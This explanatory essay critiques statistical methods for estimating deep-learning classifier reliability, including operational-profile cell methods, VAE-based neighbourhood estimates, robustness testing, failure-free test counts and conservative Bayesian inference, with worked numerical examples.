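The following explanations are inferences from the published figures and formulas, not findings of the two papers. Dong and colleagues discuss most of the assumptions involved but do not link them to the gap.

Each data point can fill only one cell, so 5,000 points would leave at least 92% of the 62,500 cells empty, and those cells would get their labels by vote.

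Suppose the true border between red and green is a vertical line at 0.500, the classifier puts it at 0.522, and the profile is uniform. The classifier mislabels everything between the two lines, so λ is 0.022. This region includes five whole columns of cells, from 0.500 to 0.520. If those cells are empty, the vote gives each one the wrong label, and the method records no errors there. In the next column, from 0.520 to 0.524, the classifier's border cuts each cell in half, so the method records an unastuteness of 0.5, which adds 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002. The estimate of λ is then 0.002, one eleventh of the true value.

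If the true border were also at 0.522, the classifier would be perfect, but its predictions would be the same, so the method would again estimate λ at 0.002. Without labelled data, the method gives the same estimate for a classifier that never errs as for one that errs on 2.2% of inputs.

The misclassified columns violate the assumption that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. But a slightly misplaced border is an ordinary error in a problem like this, and with cells this small, the classifier will often be wrong throughout some of them as a result.

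An assessor can check for this problem by changing the cell size. If the recorded errors come mainly from cells that the classifier's own border crosses, halving the cells' side length will roughly halve the estimate, even though the classifier's true λ stays the same.

The cell method gives labelled points too little weight. Labelled data in the wrong columns would reveal some of the errors, but each point affects only its own cell. In a test set of 500, one misclassified point adds 0.002 to the test error. In the cell method, it adds at most the probability of its cell, which averages 0.000016, or 125 times less. The method is meant to enlarge the test set, but it gives most of the weight to cells labelled by the classifier itself.

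**Reuse of training data.** Dong and colleagues describe the points in the running example as the training set. If the cells with data get their labels from these points, the classifier was trained on the correct answers at those points, and its training error is only 0.0005. It would probably do worse in cells around new points. In all three examples the estimate of λ lies between the training error and the test error, which is consistent with this explanation but also with several others.

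Sampling uniformly within a cell can underestimate unastuteness if operational inputs are concentrated where the classifier errs. If the highest density of operational inputs in a cell is at most k times the lowest, the true unastuteness is at most k times the value found by uniform sampling. To account for the whole gap in the running example, the density would have to vary very sharply, by a factor of at least 3.7 within cells only 0.004 wide.

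The bandwidth of 0.2 smooths the data too much. It is fifty times the side of a cell, so each data point contributes only 0.006% of its probability to its own cell, and the rest spreads across the square and beyond it. If the operational inputs formed a narrow ridge along the border, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimated ridge would be ten times as wide and a tenth as high. Errors on the ridge would receive about a tenth of their proper weight. Smoothing can also inflate the estimate if the errors are in places where inputs rarely occur.

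With this bandwidth, the estimated density cannot exceed 3.98, whatever the data. If the average unastuteness of 0.002982 is right, the estimate of λ for the running example could therefore not have exceeded 0.0119. Reaching 0.0180 would require the misclassified cells to be six times as likely as average. The search for the best bandwidth does offer some reassurance, because it would probably have selected a smaller value if the data had formed narrow ridges.

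Some of the probability also falls outside the square, about 29% of it when the points are evenly spread. The published formulas do not rescale the rest, so the cell probabilities would add up to about 0.71 and the estimate of λ would be about 29% too low. This could explain a modest part of the gap, but not a factor of four or ten.

The sparse example helps distinguish these explanations. Dong and colleagues describe its profile as relatively flat. Under a flat profile, λ equals the average unastuteness, and neither smoothing nor uneven density within cells can make a tenfold difference. The unastuteness figures must therefore be too low, unless the test set was very small or came from a different distribution. The most likely cause is wrong labels, either from votes or the reuse of training data. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation, although the three problems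 differ in other ways.

An assessor who finds such a gap should base the reliability claim on the test error and its confidence interval. The cell results can still show where errors are concentrated, and the assessor can weight them by a different profile without running the classifier again. Both uses also require correct labels.

### What the confidence bound leaves out

In the running example, the bound is only 0.000008 above the estimate. A direct test would need about 300 million labelled inputs to get an equally small standard deviation. The cell method appears this precise because its variance includes only two sources of error, the random draws within cells and the limited number of data points behind the density estimate.

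Wrong labels do not widen the bound. If the vote in cell B of the three-cell problem chose the wrong label, the true unastuteness of B is 0.96 instead of 0.04. λ is then about 0.20, but the reported bound remains 0.025.

The bound also does not include systematic error from smoothing. Drawing new datasets shows how much the density estimate would vary with different data, but every new estimate uses the same bandwidth and smooths away the same detail. The variance also does not account for an incorrect r or an unrepresentative dataset.

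The assumption of independence fails as well. The estimated probabilities of all the cells must add up to 1, so if some are too high, others must be too low. The estimates for neighbouring cells also tend to be wrong in the same direction. A data point 0.1 from the centre of one cell may be 0.104 from the centre of the next, and with a bandwidth of 0.2 its contributions to the two estimates differ by only 1%. If the sample happens to contain too few data points near a group of misclassified cells, the method underestimates the probability of the whole group.

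Suppose the classifier misclassifies every input in 100 adjacent cells, and each cell has an estimated probability of 0.00002 with a standard deviation of 0.000001. Together the cells add 0.002 to λ. If the errors in these estimates were independent, the standard deviation of this sum would be 0.00001. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 0.0001, ten times as large.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify in practice. They assume it to keep the mathematics manageable, note that other reliability models that divide the input space make the same assumption, and suggest that Bayesian methods could relax it.

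Even so, dependence cannot explain the gap between the estimates and the test errors. For a sum over m cells, it can raise the standard deviation to at most √m times its value under independence. This factor is 250 for the running example, which gives a standard deviation of at most 0.001 and a bound of at most about 0.0069. The bound is at most 0.0152 for the sparse data and 0.0072 for the dense data. All three values are lower than the test errors, so the estimates need correcting as well as their margins.

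The 97.5% confidence in the bound therefore applies only if the method's assumptions hold. An assessor who is 90% sure of those assumptions can claim at least 0.90 × 0.975, or about 88%, confidence overall. More random draws within cells would tighten the bound but would not reduce the 10% doubt about the assumptions.

### Reliability as a product

Zhao and colleagues summarise their approach in a formula:

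reliability = generalisability × robustness

In the slides *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, Zhao (2021) explains generalisability as how well the classifier handles a new data point from the future operational profile, and robustness as how good its local robustness is around that point. The slides present this as a concept and do not use it to calculate anything.

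If generalisability means accuracy on new operational inputs, it already equals the reliability, 1 − λ. Multiplying it by a robustness below 1 would count some errors twice. The formula holds for the always-"dog" classifier, which has an accuracy of 0.1 and a robustness of 1, only because multiplying by 1 leaves the accuracy unchanged.

The published results do not fit the formula either. Dividing the estimated reliability by the test accuracy gives the robustness that the formula would require:

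| | Test accuracy | Estimated reliability | Required robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.9820 | 0.9951 | 1.013 |
| Sparse data | 0.9200 | 0.9917 | 1.078 |
| Dense data | 0.9921 | 0.9948 | 1.003 |

Robustness is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Either the estimates of λ are too low, or the formula is wrong for these examples, or both.

A similar formula does hold for a different quantity. Suppose an assessor picks a labelled point at random, called the seed, and then a random point near it with the same correct label. The classifier can get the nearby point right in two ways. It may be right at the seed and keep its label, or be wrong at the seed and switch to the correct label. So

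P(nearby point right) = P(seed right) × P(label kept | seed right) + P(seed wrong) × P(switch to correct label | seed wrong)

Multiplying accuracy by robustness, with robustness measured only around seeds that the classifier gets right, omits the cases where the classifier gets a seed wrong but a nearby point right. Suppose accuracy is 0.90, robustness around correctly classified seeds is 0.95, and the classifier is right at 30% of the points near misclassified seeds. The product is 0.855, but the true probability that the classifier is right at a nearby point is 0.855 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885.

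The product is therefore a cautious estimate of how often the classifier is right on slightly altered inputs, but it is a cautious estimate of reliability only if those inputs are distributed like the ones the classifier receives in operation.

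## Applying the estimate to images and robots

An image space has too many cells for anyone to test them all, although an assessor can test every cell of a square. Cutting each of d coordinates into s intervals produces sᵈ cells. With 250 intervals per coordinate, a square has 62,500 cells and a cube has more than 15 million.

Even with larger cells, practically every cell is empty. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues use a radius of 0.1, so a neighbourhood is 0.2 wide and five intervals of that width cover the range of one colour value. An image has 3,072 colour values, which makes 5³⁰⁷² cells, or about 10²¹⁴⁷, for 60,000 images. For MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, two intervals per pixel are enough, but 784 pixels still give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, for 70,000 images.

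The same sparsity makes it hard to estimate the operational profile pixel by pixel. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes having many dimensions and little data as a basic difficulty in testing neural networks on operational inputs.

### The procedure for images

Dong and colleagues' workaround uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps each input to a space with far fewer dimensions, called the latent space, and the decoder generates inputs from points in that space (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*). Dong and colleagues compress MNIST images to 8 dimensions and CIFAR-10 images to 16.

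1. Encode each of the n available images as a point in the latent space.
2. Fit a kernel density estimate to these points. The density at an image's point becomes its weight, w_i.
3. Decode each point into a "clean" image.
4. Surround each clean image with a neighbourhood in pixel space, with a radius below the estimated r. These n neighbourhoods take the place of the cells.
5. Choose k of the n neighbourhoods at random, with replacement, and estimate the unastuteness λ_i of each by adaptive multilevel splitting.
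6. Combine the results in a weighted average.

The last step uses the formula

estimate of λ = Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i

For example, three neighbourhoods with weights of 3, 1 and 1 and unastuteness of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 give (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.20)/5 = 0.05. The variance of the estimate is

V[λ] = (Σ w_i λ_i² / Σ w_i − (estimate of λ)²) / (k − 1)

In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues divided the latent space into cells and tested only those with the highest estimated probability. This leaves out the rarer inputs, on which a classifier has usually had the least training. They also note that compression makes the profile easier to estimate but does not reduce the number of cells to test. Dividing each of eight latent dimensions into only ten intervals gives 100 million cells. Dong and colleagues report 0.43 seconds per neighbourhood for MNIST, and at that speed testing every cell would take about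 16 months. For CIFAR-10, each neighbourhood takes 6.74 seconds, so testing 25,000 takes 47 hours.

### What the workaround loses

The encoder discards detail, so it may map two photographs of road signs, one reading 30 and the other 80, to almost the same latent point. They then get almost the same weight, even if one sign is far more common. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that generative models tend to filter out changes to individual pixels. The latent density therefore describes how often each kind of image occurs and contains almost no information about the noise on it.

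The weights are also densities, but the calculation requires probabilities, which depend on both density and a region's volume. Neighbourhoods of equal size in pixel space may correspond to latent regions of different sizes, and the weights do not account for this difference. The density is uncertain too, because 8 or 16 dimensions are still many for a kernel estimate. Dong and colleagues say that the choice of bandwidth affects the estimate's accuracy most.

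Decoding moves the centre of the neighbourhood. In Huang and colleagues' underwater robot study, the VAE's reconstruction loss on test images was 0.0030. If this is the mean squared difference per colour value, as is usual, a typical value changes by about 0.055. The largest change in an image is normally much greater, so most original images would lie outside the neighbourhood of radius 0.06 around their decoded versions. The test would then examine the neighbourhood of a slightly blurred copy instead of the original's. Their later method avoids this problem by using only the encoder and keeping the original image as the centre.

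If the assessor builds neighbourhoods around existing images, each neighbourhood can take the label of its image, so there is no need to use the classifier's votes to label empty cells. But the estimate then excludes inputs unlike any in the collection. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing neighbourhoods from the data can introduce bias, and they recommend checking the selection and rebuilding it if necessary. Their variance formula does not cover this bias, and it treats the errors in the individual λ_i and in the density as negligible.

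### Balanced data and changing profiles

CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 images of each class, but few real applications are so balanced. Suppose that 90% of the inputs in use come from region A and 10% from region B, and that the classifier's error rate is 0.01 in A and 0.2 in B. The true λ is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. If the regions are the same size, a developer who collects equal numbers of images from each will estimate a density of one half for both. The estimate of λ is then 0.105, more than three times the true value. The estimate would be too low if the classifier did worse in the more common region.

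The profile can also change after the assessment. If region B's share grows from 10% to 30%, λ rises from 0.029 to 0.067, even though the classifier and its robustness stay the same. Dong and colleagues propose updating the density estimate from the stream of operational data and adding a detector for sudden changes. As long as the new inputs resemble the old ones, the assessor can reuse the local error rates with new weights and needs no new labels.

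A trained VAE gives unfamiliar inputs a lower density than inputs like its training data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa use this property to screen out invalid test cases. In a reliability estimate, however, a VAE trained without images of snow would give them very little weight, even if snow became common. The assessor would have to retrain the VAE and label some of the new images before the estimate could reflect the change.

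### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 estimates

Zhao and colleagues estimated λ for ordinarily trained networks in 2021. Dong and colleagues estimated it again with the new sampling scheme and added adversarially trained networks. The ordinarily trained networks have the same test errors in both papers.

| Network | Test error | 2021 estimate of λ | 2022 estimate of λ | Neighbourhoods in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
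| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 3.7% | 0.047% | 70,000 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | none | 0.018% | 70,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 23.4% | 31.5% | 25,000 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | none | 9.7% | 25,000 |

Both estimates from 2021 are above the test error. Of the 2022 estimates, only the one for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is above it, and the estimate for the ordinary MNIST network is nearly 80 times lower than in 2021.

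Adversarial training lowers the estimate of λ by 69% but almost doubles the test error, so the choice between the two CIFAR-10 networks depends on which measure the assessor trusts.

Some of the local results seem to reflect limits of the estimator. For one test image each, Dong and colleagues report an unastuteness of 1.93 × 10⁻²² for the adversarially trained MNIST network and 1.92 × 10⁻²² for its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Two different networks are unlikely to have such similar values by chance, and both values are almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰, so they probably mark the point at which the splitting algorithm stopped searching. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an unastuteness of 0.42 around its test image, which is large enough to check easily with plain sampling.

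### Noisy neighbourhoods and clean test images

The high estimates for CIFAR-10 are probably due mainly to the noise. The formula that adds up the cells is exact only if the test points within each cell follow the operational profile. Uniform sampling is a mild assumption in a square cell 0.004 wide, but in a CIFAR-10 neighbourhood it means changing each of 3,072 colour values independently by up to 25 of its 255 steps. These changes add visible grain to the photographs, so the neighbourhood estimate measures mistakes on grainy images rather than on the original photographs used to measure test error.

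The estimate also depends on the radius, because a larger radius allows stronger noise, which usually causes more errors. Two assessors who choose different radii can therefore get different estimates of λ for the same network, although λ itself does not depend on the radius. r-separation sets an upper limit on the radius, but it is not evidence that noise in operation will be that strong.

If the camera in use produces such noise and the test photographs don't contain it, the neighbourhood estimate may be closer to the truth than the test error. Otherwise, the estimate measures something other than λ. The assessor can check by measuring the camera's noise.

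The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network seems to break this pattern, since its estimate of 9.7% is below its test error. This is probably because many of the neighbourhoods surround training images, and the network misclassified only 0.13% of those. If the neighbourhoods came from all 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, the network's error on the original images would be about 2.8%. The estimate is well above that, as expected if noise adds errors.

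Reusing training images does not explain the MNIST results. By the same calculation, the error at the original images would be about 0.8% for the ordinary network and 1.8% for the adversarially trained one. The estimates are 16 and 100 times lower than these figures. Decoding might remove some of the odd pen strokes that cause errors, but the weights are a better explanation.

### Weighting by density twice

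The published papers do not include the following check of the weights. The images in the collection are supposed to be a random sample from the operational profile, so common kinds of image already appear more often among the n neighbourhoods. They also appear more often among the k neighbourhoods tested, because each of the n has an equal chance of selection. Multiplying each result by the density therefore counts the profile a second time.

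Take regions A and B again, with equal volumes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and error rates of 0.01 and 0.2. About 90% of the chosen neighbourhoods lie in A, and each of them has nine times the weight of a neighbourhood in B. For a large k, the weighted average approaches

(0.9² × 0.01 + 0.1² × 0.2) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.0101 / 0.82 = 0.0123

This is less than half the true value of 0.029. The correct weights depend on how the assessor chooses the neighbourhoods:

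| Choice of neighbourhoods | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the profile | Equal | 0.029 |
| In proportion to the profile | Density | 0.012 |
| Equally often from each region | Density | 0.029 |
| Equally often from each region | Equal | 0.105 |

Density weights are right if the assessor tests every cell once or chooses cells of equal volume with equal probability, so they suit the two-dimensional examples and, in principle, the latent cells of 2021. They are wrong for neighbourhoods centred on operational data. In general, each weight should be the probability under the profile divided by the probability under the scheme that produced the sample. For a dataset with half its images from each region, the weights would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B, which again give 0.029. The profile probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, must come from outside the balanced dataset.

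Double weighting lowers the estimate if the classifier errs more often on unusual inputs, as most classifiers do. If the two error rates were swapped, the true λ would be 0.181 and the doubly weighted estimate would be 0.198.

The bias can be much larger in a latent space with many dimensions. VAE training pulls the latent points towards a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose they follow one exactly in eight dimensions, the number Dong and colleagues use for MNIST. Counting the density twice produces a narrower bell curve, with a standard deviation 0.71 times as large. The 10% of inputs furthest from the centre then receive only 0.08% of the total weight. If the classifier misclassified exactly those inputs, λ would be 0.1 but the estimate would be 0.0008.

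Real latent points form clusters, so this example only roughly indicates how large the effect could be. It is still consistent with the results of Dong and colleagues, who also calculated an equally weighted average for comparison. For the ordinary MNIST network, that average was above the test error of 2.35%, so the weights reduced the result at least 50-fold. They attribute the difference to a very uneven operational profile. But if the images came from that profile, the equally weighted average already accounted for the unevenness and was the better estimate of the error rate under noise. For CIFAR-10, they found the density flatter and the two averages closer together, so double weighting probably matters less there.

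Uneven weights also make the confidence bound too narrow. The variance formula divides by k − 1, as if every neighbourhood contributed equally. With the ideal bell curve in 16 dimensions, 25,000 neighbourhoods weighted by density carry about as much information as 2,500 with equal weights. The standard deviation should then be roughly three times what the formula gives, unless the error rates vary with the density.

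Huang and colleagues repeat the problem in one of their measures, empirical global robustness, for which they sample images according to the estimated profile and then weight each by its density. However, they designed their method mainly to find adversarial examples worth correcting. For that purpose, they rank the available images by density multiplied by an indicator of vulnerability and search around the highest-ranked ones. This use of density is harmless because a search for faults does not have to produce an unbiased error rate, so the tester can favour common inputs as strongly as they like.

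### A simulated underwater robot

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to an underwater robot that inspects equipment in a simulated water tank. The robot has to recognise a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and its own docking cage. Its detector, YOLOv3, is a neural network that locates and labels objects in an image, but the estimate of λ covers only the labels.

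Each image has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values, which the VAE compresses to eight. The decoded images keep the main features of the objects and blur the background. The researchers removed images with more than one labelled object so that every neighbourhood would have a single label. The estimate therefore does not cover views such as the pipe and the docking cage together, which a robot may well see as it approaches its dock.

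Developers usually judge a detector by its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds one kind of object without false alarms. The mean of these scores over all kinds of object is the mean average precision. Adversarial training lowered this mean on test images from 0.917 to 0.854, but it also lowered the estimate of λ. The researchers conclude that the training made the detector more robust and that their method captured the improvement.

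The loss varies between objects, which the average does not show. Average precision fell from 0.911 to 0.715 for the docking cage, but only from 0.843 to 0.830 for the oil barrel. The robot's required tasks include docking without help, so a lower overall λ would not by itself show that the new detector is the better choice.

### A real ground vehicle

The second robot was a physical one, a small wheeled vehicle called Jackal that had to recognise five traffic signs. Here adversarial training was much more costly. Dong and colleagues report a fall in mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, which matches their results on training images. The test results are similar:

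| Sign | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Park | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Cross | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One-way | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Mean | 0.988 | 0.801 |

The benefit for λ also disappeared. Adversarial training had lowered the estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater robot, but the researchers took the ground vehicle result as a warning that it can harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much. The neighbourhood estimate can detect such a loss because, unlike a pure stability test, it compares predictions with the correct label.

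The table also shows why the operational profile matters for a robot. The mean gives every kind of sign the same weight. On a route where half the signs are one-way signs and the other four kinds are equally common, the weighted average after adversarial training is 0.70. If crossing signs make up half instead, it is 0.87. With ordinary training, the average is 0.99 on both routes. Average precision is not a probability of correct classification, so these figures illustrate the effect of the route but do not give a value for λ.

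Neither robot study compares the estimated λ with the misclassifications counted during later operation. The studies show that the procedure runs on realistic images, but not whether its estimates are accurate.

### A medical model and later work

Dong and colleagues compared the estimate with plain Monte Carlo sampling in one case, using CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The classifier is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. The estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 Monte Carlo draws, which supports the method's numerical accuracy but does not show that the sampled disturbances resemble the differences between real patients. The estimated reliability fell as the researchers increased the radius, so an assessor would need medical evidence for choosing one radius over another.

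Independent researchers do not seem to have repeated the image or robot estimates, but related work has used individual parts of the method. *DEM* (2024), a method for certifying classifier outputs in aerospace, uses probabilistic robustness around single inputs. It notes that a local score gives little information about a vast input space and that assessing larger regions may be more realistic.

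Research on language models has adopted the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the 2021 cell method and presents a model called HIP-LLM. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the HIP-LLM evaluation included two reading-comprehension test sets on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. Changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the inferred reliability. Using a weighted average, a user whose questions were 90% from the first task and 10% from the second would see about 87% correct answers. With those proportions reversed, the user would see about 59%. The evaluation used illustrative mixes. A real assessment would have to measure the mix in actual use, and records of use may be incomplete because of privacy rules or selective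 feedback.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) also assumes a stable profile and treats each classification as an independent draw from it. The paper describes its assumption of independent, identically distributed inputs as approximate at best.

Li, Ma and colleagues offer an alternative for assessors who have many operational images but can label only a few. Their method selects which images to label so that a small sample gives a more precise estimate of accuracy in operation. People supply the correct labels, and because the images are real operational inputs, the method needs no decoded images or artificial noise. The collected images must still represent future use, and the number of labels limits how small an error rate the method can demonstrate.

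## Adding failure-free operation to the evidence

Failure-free tests are the most direct evidence about λ, but they need many labelled inputs. Robustness evidence might help to reduce that number.

### How many tests a claim needs

The arithmetic is the same as for error-free draws from a neighbourhood. If λ is p or higher, the chance of n independent tests without an error is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − α that λ is below p, the assessor needs enough tests to bring this chance down to α:

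(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and n is about 3/p. The last column below assumes ten seconds of human work per label.

| Claim | Tests for 99% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence | Labelling time for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 in 100 | 459 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| λ below 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| λ below 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 29,956 | 83 hours |
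| λ below 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 3.0 million | 8,300 hours |

A single error raises the number of tests needed to support a limit of one in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. The classifier also needs a λ well below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. If λ is 0.0005, half the limit, the classifier gets through 2,995 tests without an error only 22% of the time. Even if λ is 0.0001, about one in four attempts at the full 2,995 tests fails. A developer who retrains the classifier after an error has to start again with new inputs.

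### The limit for very high reliability

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed how quickly this approach reaches its limits. Its main example was the requirement that critical aircraft systems cause fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, so the requirement is not absurdly strict.

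They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model, the probability of a further t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer therefore has an even chance of seeing another t₀ hours of correct operation. An even chance of 10⁹ further hours requires 10⁹ hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. For a classifier, 95% confidence in an error rate below one in 10⁹ would require three billion labels, which would take about 950 years at ten seconds each.

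Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could make up the difference. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success, which is well short of near-certainty. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but they judged that the improvement was not dramatic. An observer who wants to claim a median of a million hours to the first failure after only 1,000 hours of testing practically has to believe the claim before the test.

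Later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The pair rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking procedure notices every failure. For a classifier, a person usually does the checking, and may overlook the classifier's mistakes after seeing its answer before giving their own.

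### Choosing which inputs to label

When inputs are sampled at random, most of those labelled are ones the classifier gets right. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduced DeepEST, a method that looks for errors while still estimating accuracy. DeepEST picks the first image at random. For each later pick, with probability 0.8 it favours suspicious images, such as those on which the classifier's confidence score is below 0.7, and otherwise it picks at random. To keep the estimate unbiased, it divides each new error by the probability of having chosen that image.

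DeepEST was tested with 200 labels on five combinations of network and dataset. One MNIST network had a true accuracy of 99.05%, with 95 errors in the whole collection. On average, a random sample contained 1.9 of these errors, whereas DeepEST found 44.6 using the confidence score. The results for accuracy estimates were mixed. A version that combined the confidence score with distance from the training data had a smaller mean squared error than random sampling in three cases, by factors of 3 to 17, and a larger one in the other two, by factors of 1.5 and 2.

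*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger comparison, was less favourable to DeepEST. It tested eight sampling methods, again with 200 labels. Most estimated accuracy about as well as simple random sampling, but DeepEST was one of two that did worse. On MNIST, DeepEST still found 80.5 errors on average, against 14.6 for random sampling. A simpler method, which selects each image with a probability proportional to the classifier's lack of confidence, found 69.8 without DeepEST's loss of precision.

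In an invented example, a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 operational images, so λ is 0.01. Ninety of the errors are among the 1,000 images on which it has low confidence, and the other 10 are among the 9,000 on which it has high confidence. Labelling 200 images chosen at random gives an estimate of λ with a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. Labelling 100 random images from each group, and weighting the results by group size, reduces the standard error to 0.41 points. Random sampling from the full set would need almost three times as many labels to be as precise.

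But a single error in the high-confidence sample adds 0.9/100 = 0.009 to the estimate, almost as much as the true λ. Guerriero and colleagues observed such spikes in the other weak method in their comparison. The gain also disappears when the sample contains no errors. An assessor who doesn't trust the confidence score must allow for all the errors being in the high-confidence group. The 95% upper bound on λ is then 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for 200 error-free random tests. These methods help estimate moderate error rates and find faults to correct, but they don't shorten a failure-free demonstration unless the assessor has separate evidence about where the errors are.

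*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, reports that budgets of around 200 labels are common in this research. Such budgets are far too small to support claims about rare errors. In Guerriero and colleagues' experiments on sample size, 18 of 30 small random samples for the MNIST network contained no errors, so each gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. If each sample had 50 images, about that many would be expected to contain no errors.

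### Why perturbed copies are not new tests

Robustness testing seems to make up for the shortage of labels. An assessor with 1,000 labelled operational images can make 10,000 randomly perturbed copies of each, give every copy its original's label, and run ten million tests. If none fails and the tests are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on λ is 0.00003%.

The copies of one image are not independent of one another, because a classifier that gets one right will probably get the others right too. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two copies of the same image, N the number of images and m the number of copies of each. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the average over all the copies is

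σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (N × m)

With n independent tests, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective sample size:

n = N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.9, the effective sample size is 10,000,000/9,000.1, or about 1,100. Ten copies of each image would give 1,099, and no number of copies can raise it above 1,000/0.9 = 1,111. As a rough guide, the upper bound on λ is therefore about 0.27%, nearly 10,000 times the naive figure.

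The assessor also has to know ρ. If no copy fails, the results contain no information about ρ, and assuming a low value would make the estimate falsely precise again.

Even this calculation assumes that the average error rate on the copies equals λ. Suppose that 0.2% of operational images show snow and the classifier gets all of them wrong, so λ is 0.002. A sample of 1,000 images has a 13.5% chance of containing no snow. If it contains none, none of the ten million copies shows snow either, because pixel noise does not turn a dry road into a snowy one. Testing perturbed copies can find fragile spots around known images, but new operational inputs are needed to find conditions that the sample missed.

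### Conservative Bayesian inference

Robustness evidence can also enter the calculation before the operational tests begin. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about λ, and then reweights each possible value by how probable it makes the test results. In the 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues propose that robustness verification and other development work should justify the prior, and that failure-free operation should then strengthen it.

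No assessor knows enough to specify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of values of λ. Filling the gaps with a convenient curve can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that λ is at most 0.0001". Its result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those statements.

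Let θ be the prior confidence that λ is at most p₀, and let p be the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. After n failure-free tests, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that λ ≤ p = A / (A + B)

where A is the average of (1 − λ)ⁿ under the prior, counting only values of λ up to p, and B is the same average counting only values above p. The confidence is lowest when A is as small and B as large as the prior statement allows.

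1. A share θ of the belief has to lie at or below p₀. Since (1 − λ)ⁿ falls as λ rises, this share adds least to A when it all sits at p₀, where it contributes θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ.
2. The remaining share, 1 − θ, lies above p₀. Any part of it between p₀ and p would add to A, so the worst case puts all of it above p.
3. Above p, it adds most to B when it sits as close to p as possible, where it contributes (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ.

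The lowest possible confidence is therefore

θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For p₀ = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, (1 − p₀)ⁿ is 0.905 and (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.368. With θ = 0.9, the confidence is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 0.96. With θ = 0.5, it is about 0.71.

| Prior confidence θ | Confidence after 1,000 tests | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 5,710 |
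| 0.50 | 0.71 | 3,270 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 2,050 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 830 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 |

Whatever the value of θ, 1,000 failure-free tests multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 2.46, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior. With a weak prior (θ below about 0.56), the conservative method needs more tests than the 2,995 required by the ordinary calculation, because it assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not specified. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make road testing of autonomous vehicles feasible only if confidence is already relatively high.

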